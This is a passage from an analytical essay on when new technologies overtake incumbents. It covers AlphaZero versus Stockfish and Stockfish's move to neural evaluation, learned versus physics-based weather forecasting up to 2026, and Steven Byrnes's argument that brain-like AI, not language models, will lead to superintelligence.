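Go also suited learned programs better than chess did, which complicates the comparison between the two games. Silver and colleagues note that a local pattern of stones works the same way almost anywhere on a Go board, which matches a convolutional network's use of the same filters everywhere. In chess, however, a queen can cross the board in one move, and pawns behave differently depending on their rank. Learned programs therefore had an advantage in Go, where hand-written programs were also weaker.

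### AlphaZero and Stockfish

DeepMind next removed the human games from the training. AlphaZero, its program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, started with the rules and a network with random weights, and learned by playing against itself. The network gives each possible move a probability, p, and predicts the result, v, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. After each game, training adjusts the weights to reduce

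(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

where z is the actual result, π is the share of the search devoted to each move, and the sum covers all the moves. (A small extra term discourages large weights.) The first part makes the network better at predicting results. The second makes its first guess at a move more like the choice the search reached after further calculation. A better guess then makes the next search more effective, so the two improve together.

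AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and 44 million games, which DeepMind generated on 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips. DeepMind then tested it against Stockfish, a free program with a hand-written evaluation that had won the leading computer chess championship in 2016. The table combines the first results with those in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, a fuller study that Silver, Hubert and colleagues published a year later. The computer settings for 2018 also draw on ChessBase.

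| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processing | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| Memory for positions already searched | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's lead in Elo points | 100 | 52 |

*Elo* is the standard rating system for chess players. A player rated D points above an opponent is expected to average 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half. A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64%, and a 52-point lead gives about 57%.

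Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's creators, objected to the first match in a statement that Pineta reposted as *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. He said that Stockfish's programmers had worked hard on when the program should spend more time on a move, and that this work was useless with a fixed minute per move. He also said that DeepMind had used a year-old version and run it with far more threads than anyone had properly tested. chess24 recounts that others complained Stockfish had too little memory.

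The second match addressed most of these complaints, and AlphaZero still won clearly. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening library. But the complaints had some substance. The score in the second match implies a lead about half as large as in 2017. That difference is too large to be mostly luck, though the conditions changed in several ways at once. ChessBase called the second result roughly the same as the first and put AlphaZero's lead at 104 points, which doesn't fit the score.

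Hardware is harder to equalize. AlphaZero used four of Google's chips, which Stockfish could not have used, and each was about as fast for this purpose as a high-end graphics card. In the second match, AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 60 million. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Hardware alone cannot explain the result unless the four chips provided more than ten times as much useful computing power as Stockfish's processors.

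AlphaZero also needed the search method developed for Go programs. Monte Carlo tree search had been much weaker than alpha-beta search in chess, but Silver and colleagues suggest that it is less affected by a network's errors. Suppose ten positions are all even, and a network scores nine correctly at 0 and one wrongly at +3. A search that takes the highest score will return +3, while one that averages the scores will return 0.3. If this explanation is right, the earlier learned chess programs were held back partly by their search method.

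AlphaZero's lead over hand-written evaluation did not last long. Leela Chess Zero, a similar program built by volunteers, beat Stockfish in a championship final in early 2019. Stockfish still used its hand-written evaluation when it won the next final later that year, beating AllieStein, another program with a learned evaluation, by 14 wins to 5 with 81 draws, according to *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal*. For a couple of years, neither approach was consistently better.

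### Where the curves crossed

Under the crossing-level rule, the incumbent is first to reach any goal below the level at which the entrant overtakes it, and the entrant is first to reach any goal above that level. In chess, neural networks and the older programs were about equal between 2017 and 2020, when both were far stronger than any human. The crossing was therefore well above the human champion's level, which the older programs reached first. In Go, networks overtook the older programs when those programs still needed a handicap of about four stones against professionals. The champion's level was above that crossing, and networks reached that level first.

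The entrenched method in Go, Monte Carlo tree search, had replaced hand-written evaluation less than ten years before AlphaGo arrived. AlphaGo built on the older programs by keeping their search, so the assumption that rival technologies develop independently fails here. AlphaGo's success also doesn't prove that Monte Carlo search without networks could never have beaten a champion. Handicaps had fallen from nine stones to four in about five years. They then stopped falling for a while, but researchers moved to networks before anyone could find the limit of search alone.

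A more basic objection to using the rule this way is that the explanation is circular if we locate the crossing by asking which approach beat the champion first. Games between programs avoid this problem by giving a separate estimate of where the curves crossed, but that estimate is available only after the games have been played. The rule is a forecast only if someone can estimate the crossing level in advance.

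Experts did not predict these advances well. Silver, Huang and colleagues wrote that people had thought a Go program's win over a professional was "at least a decade away." DeepMind had an interest in making its result look surprising, but Coulom had also guessed in 2014 that such a win might take ten years. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, predicted that a machine could play Go at world-champion level within ten years. He was right about the date, but he expected the machine to use the same kind of brute-force search as Deep Blue. Shortly before AlphaZero, many chess programmers still believed alpha-beta search was inherently superior.

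It was well known, however, that a Go evaluation was hard to write, and this was a good reason to expect hand-written programs to stall below the champion. It was much less useful for predicting which approach would replace them, because Monte Carlo search was already improving without such an evaluation. Better evidence for networks came in December 2014, when a team including Silver and AlexNet's Ilya Sutskever reported that a convolutional network using no search had won 97% of its games against GNU Go, a program built on hand-written knowledge. About a year before the match with Fan Hui, an observer could therefore have seen that networks were promising, but not that they would beat Lee so soon.

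### Stockfish replaces its evaluation

Stockfish's developers adopted a learned evaluation network called NNUE in August 2020 but kept alpha-beta search. NNUE was first used in shogi. It runs quickly on an ordinary processor because most moves change the position of only one or two pieces, so the program can update its earlier calculation for those pieces instead of starting again. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports that the network gained about 90 Elo points over the hand-written evaluation in two large tests.

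For a time Stockfish contained both a hand-written evaluation and a neural network. By July 2023, removing the hand-written one lowered the program's rating by only about 2 points, according to the test results in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023). The 2024 release notes for Stockfish 16.1 announced its removal.

The hand-written evaluation was by then far behind the network. Pohl (2025), in *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE*, tested Stockfish 16 with each evaluation and rated it at 3,779 with the network and 3,484 without. Another programmer, Jörg Oster, replied that developers had since tuned the search to suit the network, so the evaluation alone might not explain the whole difference. The last version designed around the hand-written evaluation was rated 3,470 on the same list. Three years of changes to the search had therefore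 added only 14 points to the program's rating with the old evaluation, which supports Oster's point.

Stockfish remained the strongest chess program by adopting the most important part of its rivals, a neural network that evaluates positions. It later used a rival to train that network as well. According to the release notes for Stockfish 19, the training data included hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero.

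## Learned weather forecasting against physical simulation, 2018 to 2026

Forecasters have simulated the weather on computers since the 1950s. In 2018, neural networks that learned from past weather could compete only with very crude simulations. By 2023 they beat the best simulation on most standard measures, and the main European and American forecasting centers now run both kinds of system. The networks still rely on simulations for most of their training data and usually for their estimate of the current weather.

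### How a simulation makes a forecast

*Numerical weather prediction* divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and calculates how the air in each will change. It needs a starting temperature, pressure, humidity and wind for every box, and no set of instruments provides them. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) points out that most satellite observations do not measure these quantities directly.

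Forecasters fill the gaps by *data assimilation*, which combines the latest observations with a recent short-range forecast, as ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains. Suppose the forecast for a box is 20°C, a thermometer there reads 22°C, and the forecast's typical error is twice the thermometer's. The best estimate is 21.6°C, which gives the thermometer four times as much weight as the forecast. Forecasters call the estimate for the whole grid the *analysis*.

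The model then applies the equations of physics a few minutes at a time. If a box 9 kilometers wide is at 10°C, the next box upwind is at 16°C and the wind blows at 10 meters a second, then in five minutes the wind replaces a third of the air in the first box and warms the box to about 12°C. A real model also calculates pressure, sunlight, condensation and much else. Halving the width of the boxes requires four times as many columns of air and twice as many time steps, so it takes about eight times as much computing.

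Finer grids, better physics and more satellites have steadily improved forecasts. In a 2015 review, Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet put the gain at about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was about as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier.

### Predicting the next state from past ones

A learned model is a neural network with no equations of motion built in. Most learn from ERA5, a *reanalysis* in which ECMWF used one version of its physical model to reconstruct the weather of past decades from old observations. The network receives the state of the atmosphere at one time, often along with the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours later. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the error, as in image recognition. Several of these models used the years from 1979 to 2017, which contain about 57,000 states at six-hour intervals.

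To forecast ten days ahead, the network feeds its own output back in 40 times. A simulation with five-minute steps needs 2,880 steps, each with far more detailed calculations.

In 2018 Peter Dueben and Peter Bauer of ECMWF trained a network to predict a single quantity, the height at which air pressure falls to about half its surface value, on a grid with boxes more than 600 kilometers wide. Its forecasts were better than assuming the weather would stay the same, but only about as good as those of very coarse physical models. By 2022 Ryan Keisler had built a network that forecast about as well as the leading physical models, at least when he compared them on a grid with boxes about 100 kilometers wide.

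Pangu-Weather, from the Chinese company Huawei, and GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, moved ahead of physical simulation in 2023. Both used boxes about 25 kilometers wide. Their developers compared them with HRES, the single high-resolution forecast from ECMWF's physical model, on weather from 2018, which they had kept out of the training data. Pangu-Weather's typical error in that same pressure height five days ahead was about 30 meters, compared with 34 for HRES. GraphCast was more accurate than HRES on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length.

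These comparisons somewhat favored the networks because they were trained to minimize squared error, and the forecast that minimizes it is the average of all plausible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to be 34, 36, 38 or 40°C. Forecasting the average, 37, gives a root-mean-square error of 2.2 degrees, while picking one of the four outcomes at random gives 3.2. A physical run like HRES produces one possible outcome, so it can score worse than the average even if its physics is perfect. *AIFS* (2024) reports that ECMWF's own learned model and GraphCast performed much more like each other than like the physical model, as one would expect from two networks with similar training and the same data.

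GenCast, which DeepMind published in December 2024, allowed a fairer test. It produces an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts whose spread represents the uncertainty, and DeepMind compared it with ECMWF's physical ensemble. GenCast did better on 97% of the forecasts tested. Punto Informatico's *Google svela l'AI meteo che usa i dati satellitari in tempo reale* repeats this figure. Blurring could not explain the result, because the scores penalized ensembles with the wrong spread.

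### What the forecasting centers run

ECMWF says it put its learned Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) into regular service in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that the single forecast gained about a day on the physical model in the medium range for wind at 100 meters and sunlight reaching the ground, so a six-day AIFS forecast was about as good as a five-day forecast from the physical model. ECMWF found that the ensemble version improved some scores by up to 25% but was worse for temperature at around 16 kilometers up.

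ECMWF (2026) upgraded both systems on May 12, 2026, and still runs them side by side. It also stopped running learned models developed by others, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The new AIFS forecasts ocean waves, with wave-height errors about 10% lower than those of ECMWF's physical wave system, according to *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026). This improvement, too, is worth about a day of lead time, or roughly a decade of progress at the historical rate.

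The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced its learned models in December 2025. The main one, AIGFS, is an adapted Google DeepMind model (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*). A 16-day forecast takes about 40 minutes and 0.3% of the computing that NOAA's physical model needs. TechSpot notes that this comparison excludes the energy used in training.

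NOAA's 31-member learned ensemble extends useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours compared with its physical ensemble and uses 9% of the computing, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). The agency also runs a hybrid that pools the two ensembles. The hybrid consistently beat both in early tests, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). Having 62 members instead of 31 explains little of the improvement, because in a well-calibrated ensemble it would reduce the mean squared error of the average forecast by only about 1.6%. The physical model probably makes different mistakes from the learned one, so it is worth keeping even where it is less accurate.

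### What the learned models still need from the old ones

Learned weather models depend on the physical model. They learn from its reconstructions of past weather, and most of them start each forecast from its analysis of current conditions. This is also true of models built outside the big forecasting centers, such as the private model in *WeatherMesh-3* (2025), which starts from analyses made by ECMWF and NOAA.

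AIFS takes its starting values from ECMWF's physical model, so upgrades to that model can make its forecasts worse. After one upgrade changed the starting values for soil moisture, AIFS began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system, a fault that ECMWF (2026) called "Rain Pox." Before the May 2026 upgrade, tests showed that the new analysis would make AIFS worse, so the developers retrained it with five months of data from a prototype of the new physical model. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that retraining helped, but errors in Arctic surface temperature were still up to 30% larger than before when measured against the analysis. Measured against observations, the AIFS ensemble generally remained better than the upgraded physical model even there.

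The choice of data for scoring forecasts matters because an analysis is built partly from a physical forecast. *AIFS* reports that, for forecasts one day ahead, the learned model scored worse than the physical model against analyses but not against weather balloon readings.

Other learned systems have also used data from the methods they replaced. Neural translation learned from texts that researchers had collected for phrase-based systems, and AlphaGo learned from human games. Once those data existed, the new systems could keep using them, and AlphaZero later needed no human games. ERA5 is also a lasting resource, but every new forecast needs a fresh analysis. Learned models therefore depend on the physical model much as steamers depended on sailing ships to keep delivering coal.

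A newcomer trained on the incumbent's data can become more accurate than the incumbent. ERA5 combines the physical model with observations from the time being reconstructed, so a network trained on it learns what the weather did next, including where a physical forecast would have been wrong. The network also learns any errors that remain in the reconstruction. *WeatherNext 3*, which describes Google's latest learned model, lists these inherited errors as one of the two main weaknesses of earlier systems.

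### Forecasting from observations alone

ECMWF is trying to forecast the weather without a physical model. *GraphDOP* (2024) describes a network that learns only from observations and starts its forecasts from them. It takes in 12 hours of satellite, balloon and surface measurements and predicts what the same instruments will record later.

Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026), in *AI-DOP*, compared an improved version with the physical model for June 2022, using instrument readings as the standard. In the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, the results depended on altitude:

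| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Temperature 2 meters above the ground | GraphDOP ahead at first (error of 1.8°C against 2.4°C), level by day 4 |
| Wind 10 meters above the ground | GraphDOP ahead to day 10 |
| Temperature, wind and pressure height aloft | Level for 24 to 36 hours, then the physical model ahead |

The surface results make GraphDOP look somewhat better than it is, because it had learned to predict station readings, while the physical model's output was an average for a box about 30 kilometers wide, coarser than the grid ECMWF uses for its actual forecasts. GraphDOP's errors were also larger in winter. Its weaker performance higher in the atmosphere matters more for forecasts beyond a few days, because the large-scale flow there steers the weather below.

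By November 2026 ECMWF was running a real-time prototype that can produce a forecast within minutes of the latest observations arriving, though so far it uses data from only some of the available instruments. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) claims state-of-the-art results for short-range forecasts of a single region from ObsCast, a system that uses no data from physical models in training or operation.

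Google's WeatherNext 3, released in September 2026, takes in new satellite images every hour and learns partly from weather stations, but its training still includes ECMWF's reanalysis. In Google's own tests, its rainfall forecasts had errors up to 50% lower than those of physical models, measured against satellite estimates of rain. WeatherNext 3 had an advantage on that test because its training targets included the same satellite product.

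### Record-breaking weather

A network trained only on past weather might fail on weather more extreme than anything in its training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this with readings from 2018 and 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 local record for that calendar month. For 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They counted each grid box separately, so one heat wave could produce thousands of records.

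GraphCast and another learned model, FuXi, beat HRES on temperature over the whole year, and all three learned models tested beat it on wind. For record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors than all of them at nearly every forecast length. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew as records were broken by wider margins. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the models' predictions. Fischer told Carbon Brief that the result was a "warning shot" against replacing physical models too quickly.

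The most direct reply came from university researchers, not the models' developers. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that models trained to predict the average outcome will inevitably produce mild forecasts for extreme days. They instead compared 2022 ensemble forecasts from GenCast, Google's newer WeatherNext 2 and ECMWF's physical model. They also included a version of the physical ensemble with a simple statistical correction, since forecasters rarely publish raw output.

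| | Physical ensemble | Corrected physical ensemble | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall temperature error, three days ahead | baseline | 14% lower | 17% lower | 25% lower |
| Error in the predicted chance of a heat record, three days ahead | baseline | 14% lower | 21% lower | 24% lower |
| Heat records hotter than every member predicted, half a day to five days ahead | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

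The corrected physical ensemble missed few records partly because it predicted about 39% more than occurred. The learned ensembles predicted nearly the right number.

The ranking depended partly on which data the forecasts were checked against. The results above use ECMWF's operational analysis. When checked against ERA5, the physical ensemble was better at predicting the chance of a record three days ahead, but the learned ones were better three and a half days ahead, when it was daytime over most land. When checked against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the learned ensembles were again better, by 7% to 19%. The study covers only heat in a single year, and ECMWF has since given its physical ensemble a finer grid.

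Wessel and colleagues make a strong case that learned ensembles can forecast record heat, but their explanation of the earlier result is incomplete. In the example with four possible temperatures, if the maximum turns out to be 40°C, the average forecast is 3 degrees too low, but an outcome picked at random has a root-mean-square error of 3.7 degrees. Blurring alone therefore does not make the average less accurate than a random outcome, even on an extreme day. HRES must have had some other advantage. In 2022 its forecast was above the physical ensemble's average in more than 80% of record cases, whereas a random member's would be above it about half the time. HRES may have captured local heat that coarser models missed. It may also have benefited from being scored against an analysis made with the same model.

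The ensemble study did not cover cold and wind records, so they remain evidence in the physical model's favor. In a 2026 presentation, Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which learned models predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better than HRES, but physical models predicted their intensity better.

### A higher ceiling or a lower cost?

The learned models are cheaper to run and more accurate on most standard measures, and their gain of about a day in lead time is substantial. But the physical model can still improve, so this lead doesn't show that learned models can ultimately reach higher accuracy. ECMWF reports that an experimental version of its physical model with grid boxes 4.4 kilometers wide scores better than its standard one. A simple statistical correction also closed more than half of the physical ensemble's gap with WeatherNext 2 in overall temperature error.

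Chaos limits both learned and physical forecasts. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) explains that small errors in the starting state grow until they swamp the forecast, and that most of the information in that state is gone after about two weeks. ECMWF's experimental learned model for longer forecasts has smaller systematic errors than the physical ensemble, but its skill from the second week to the sixth is only equal to the ensemble's.

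A learned model that starts from the physical model's analysis also starts with its errors. It can still forecast better by adding fewer errors of its own, but that advantage ends once the starting errors dominate. If those errors double every two days, halving them at the start would add about two days of useful forecast with either kind of model. Learning directly from observations might reduce the starting errors, because current data assimilation leaves some of the information in satellite measurements unused. Results from GraphDOP, which learns this way, do not yet show such an improvement for the upper air, where its forecasts still fall behind the physical model's after about a day and a half.

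## Brain-like AI against language models, 2020 to 2026

Learned systems were the newcomers in vision, Go and weather forecasting, but in the race to AGI a learned system is the incumbent. Language models have the data, the computers and the customers. The method that might overtake them would also learn from experience, but in a way closer to the brain's. Nobody has built it, so there is no performance curve to compare with theirs, and both sides have to rely on indirect arguments.

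### The head-start argument

The argument that language models will reach AGI first has three premises: they are already close to it, they are still improving, and every rival is far behind.

The conclusion could be false even if all the premises are true. In the worked example with logistic curves, the incumbent was still improving and far ahead of the entrant less than four years before the entrant reached a goal the incumbent could never reach.

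The argument therefore depends on a fourth premise, that AGI lies below the ceiling of language models. If it does, a long head start is nearly decisive under the crossing-level rule. Otherwise, language models won't reach AGI however long their head start is.

The third premise also depends on the assumption that a serious rival would be visible years before it won, as steamships and transistors were. The absence of a rival is reassuring only if that is true, and some people who expect brain-like AGI think it would appear with almost no warning.

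### Language models in late 2026

The premise that language models are still improving has the best support. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the best model's score rose from 125.8 in March 2023 to 142.3 in December 2024 and 167 in September 2026. Progress should slow as a technology nears its ceiling, but the yearly gain rose from about 9 points in the first period to 14 in the second.

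But no score on the index corresponds to AGI, so it can't show how close the models are to it. The index also reflects the tests that go into it, most of which have clear answers.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, uses a more concrete measure. It finds the task length at which a model succeeds in half its attempts, counting length as the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

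A third test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. By September, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by ARC Prize, which runs the test, OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with the standard supporting software and 99.9% with software that included features designed by OpenAI. The difference shows how much a result can depend on the supporting software. ARC Prize does not claim that the model is AGI.

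Predictions in 2023 that language models were about to level off were wrong. It is still unknown whether the models will level off before AGI. For most of two decades, gas-discharge lamps wrongly appeared to have finished improving.

### The argument from the cortex

Steven Byrnes studies how to make brain-like AGI safe and hopes nobody builds it before someone works that out. He nevertheless argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that brain-like AGI will be the route to *superintelligence*, an AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

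He counts an AI as AGI only if it can write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, with no human help. He believes language models will never carry out projects like that, however their makers train them or build software around them. People do carry out such projects, so some learning method makes them possible.

His evidence is the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, which consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks it is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts with random connections. For readers who doubt this, he argues from the whole brain instead. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet the same design enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets.

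It is hard to deny that the cortex uses a method capable of general intelligence, and that this method differs from a language model. But that doesn't imply that language models will fail to get there by another route, or that anyone is about to work out how the cortex learns. People knew from birds that flight was possible thousands of years before they flew. By Byrnes's own account, decades of work and billions of dollars have produced dozens of theories of the cortex that contradict one another, and only toy simulations based on them.

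One commenter on Byrnes's post doubts that the cortex uses much that machine learning lacks. The brain cannot run backpropagation in the form computers use, so neuroscientists might see a familiar algorithm without recognizing it. The commenter defers to Beren Millidge, who has a background in neuroscience and thinks machine learning has already found many of the cortex's methods. If Millidge is right, language models may already contain most of what Byrnes is waiting for.

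In this essay Byrnes mostly states his belief about the ceiling of language models without defending it, but he gives one reason. He argues that language models get nearly all their ability from imitating human text, which quickly gives them what people already know but no clear way to go beyond it. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, so there would be no particular reason for its ability to stop at the human level. He points out that children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, while a language model trained on text without grammar would not.

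Results from 2026 count against this reason, because a system confined to existing human knowledge should not produce new theorems. AI companies now also train language models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and in October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can verify. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) presents them as new results, though the company has acknowledged that those without such proofs could contain errors.

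However, mathematics is an unusually favorable case because a computer can check a proof in seconds. A company takes years to succeed or fail, and nobody can start a million companies for practice. The manuscripts weaken the claim that imitation sets a general ceiling, but they don't show whether language models can do the kind of project Byrnes uses as his test.

### A thousand times less computing

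Training GPT-4, mostly in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like system could reach human level with a thousandth as many, on something like one gaming graphics card. In practice, he expects researchers to use around ten data-center chips and finish in a couple of weeks. Ten Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed would need a little over three weeks for 2 × 10²² operations, so his figures roughly agree.

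Byrnes's figures may not match the brain. Another commenter estimates that the brain performs roughly 3 × 10²³ operations over a lifetime, 15 times Byrnes's figure, and that this much computing would cost about $200,000. A third objects that the hard part is moving signals between the brain's vast number of connections, and that matching it would take 5,000 graphics processors. That number deserves little weight, because it came from a chatbot and the commenter had not checked it, but the point about connections is fair, because graphics processors are better at simple arithmetic than at moving signals.

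Byrnes argues that a new method need not follow today's relationship between computing and performance, and he cites a comparison from 2020. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained two kinds of network to predict text: the transformer, the design behind current language models, and the LSTM, an older recurrent network. Transformers predicted better, and their advantage grew as the networks got larger.

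The difference lay in how the two use earlier text. An LSTM compresses everything it has read into a memory of fixed size, while a transformer can directly access any earlier word within its range. The two were about equally good near the beginning of a passage, but LSTMs stopped benefiting from additional text after roughly a hundred words, and transformers kept improving.

Kaplan and colleagues plotted this comparison against the number of weights, not the amount of computing, so it does not quite fit Byrnes's point. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the two designs by amount of computing and found that the transformer's error falls more steeply as computing increases. They could explain part of the improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and they attribute most of that part to the switch to the transformer.

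A small difference in steepness leads to a large difference in required computing at scale. Suppose error falls in proportion to C^(−0.05) for transformers and C^(−0.04) for LSTMs, where C is the amount of computing, measured in units of the amount at which the two are equal. To match a transformer trained with C, an LSTM needs C^(0.05/0.04), or C^1.25, which is C^0.25 times as much computing. The exponents are invented, but the gap grows with scale whenever one curve is steeper.

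| Transformer's computing, relative to the point of equality | Extra computing an LSTM needs |
|---|---|
| 100 times | 3 times |
| 10,000 times | 10 times |
| 1 million times | 32 times |
| 100 million times | 100 times |

A researcher comparing the two on small models would have seen a modest improvement and no sign of how large it would become. Someone testing a brain-like method on toy problems today could underestimate it in the same way. But the history only partly supports Byrnes, because the transformer's advantage was greatest with enormous amounts of computing, while he expects a brain-like method to show its advantage with very little.

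The commenter who cited Millidge also says that several newer designs, some of them recurrent, match transformers without clearly beating them, and lists RWKV, xLSTM, Mamba and Based. The commenter takes this as a sign that they all share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale, but gives no measurements. All four learn by backpropagation from predicting text, and a brain-like method would change how they learn. So even if the commenter is right, their similar performance is a reason to expect little from rearranging the network, but only a weak reason to expect little from a different way of learning.

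### What the brain-inspired puzzle solvers owed to the brain

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) drew millions of views online in June 2025. Sapient, a Singapore company, built it based loosely on how the brain works at several speeds. One part of the network plans slowly, and another quickly fills in the details. With only 27 million weights and about 1,000 training puzzles, it reportedly solved 41% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, an earlier test from ARC Prize. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

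ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles and 2% on a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. The run on 100 hidden puzzles cost less than $150, including training. ARC Prize then used the public puzzles to find out where the system's performance came from, changing one part at a time.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer of the same size in place of the fast and slow parts | Within about 5 points of HRM |
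| One chance to revise the answer, instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Eight passes over the answer, instead of one | Twice as high |
| Training only on examples from the 400 test puzzles, without 560 others | 31% instead of 41% |
| 300 altered copies of each puzzle, instead of 1,000 | Almost none |

The two-speed design, the brain-inspired part, contributed little. HRM also used more computing than the transformer, which may account for some of the 5 points. Most of the benefit came from letting the network revise its answer, especially during training, and ARC Prize notes that an earlier system, the Universal Transformer, had a similar loop. HRM was also severely limited because it recognized each puzzle by a label, so it could attempt only puzzles whose examples it had trained on.

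Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model replaced HRM's two parts with a single network of about 7 million weights. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. Like HRM, it depended on labels. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that the model's score fell to zero when the correct label was replaced with a blank or random one. Voting among 1,000 attempts added nearly 11 points to its score.

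The approach still has some promise on narrow problems. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) raised HRM's accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles from 54.5% to 96.9%, though it treated the two-part design as irrelevant to its analysis. Meanwhile, language models have nearly reached the maximum score on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 97.5% for that model, though training it cost vastly more than $150.

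None of this tests Byrnes's claim about the cortex, because HRM and its successor have a brain-inspired layout but learn by backpropagation. The component tests are still a useful warning, because without them people would probably have kept crediting the two-speed design for HRM's performance.

### Who is paying for the alternatives

Investors and donors have recently put much more money into looking for alternatives to language models. Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, relays a Wired report that Bezos supplied about a fifth of the money. Flourish plans its own neuroscience laboratory to study *cortical columns*, structures of neurons that may correspond to the cortex's repeating units. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. In the meantime, it wants to offer a model for consumer devices that keeps learning as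 people use it. Low power use is one of its main aims, so it may find early customers who care about battery life, as the first transistor makers did.

The Astera Institute, a private research funder, made a longer commitment, announcing more than $600 million over a decade for neuroscience under Doris Tsao, who studies how the brain recognizes faces and objects (Astera, 2025). Two months later, its co-founder announced over $1 billion across the coming decade for brain-inspired AGI, an effort led by Dileep George (McCaleb, 2026). The second announcement does not make clear whether the two sums overlap. George's earlier company, Vicarious, became known for a brain-inspired system that learned from few examples to read the distorted text websites use to block bots.

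McCaleb argues that commercial investment in transformers could trap the field in a design that is better than similar designs but not the best overall. This lock-in argument has the usual weakness that nobody has yet shown the neglected alternative to be better. Astera's funding could be used to test whether it is. At $100 million a year or more, the funding exceeds what IBM spent on Josephson computing, even after adjusting for inflation, and it doesn't depend on early sales.

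Two other companies follow the brain less closely. Flapping Airplanes has $180 million in seed funding, according to Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026), and wants to build models that learn from far less data. The Decoder reports the company's estimate that people are 100,000 to a million times as data-efficient as current models. The lower figure is plausible. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words, while Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on roughly 11 trillion, 50,000 times as many. This comparison leaves out everything people see and whatever evolution built in. Fortune (2026) reports that The Biological Computing Co., which models how living neurons respond to information, has raised $25 million.

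So far these organizations have mainly announced plans. None has shown a system that competes with language models on general tasks, and the premise that no rival is near still looks correct.

### From first results to superintelligence

Byrnes accepts that no rival is visible, but he doesn't find this reassuring. He guesses that once a brain-like method does anything that looks impressive and relevant to AGI, it will need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, puts the same stretch at millions of person-years. Byrnes expects it to take at most two calendar years, and perhaps only a single training run.

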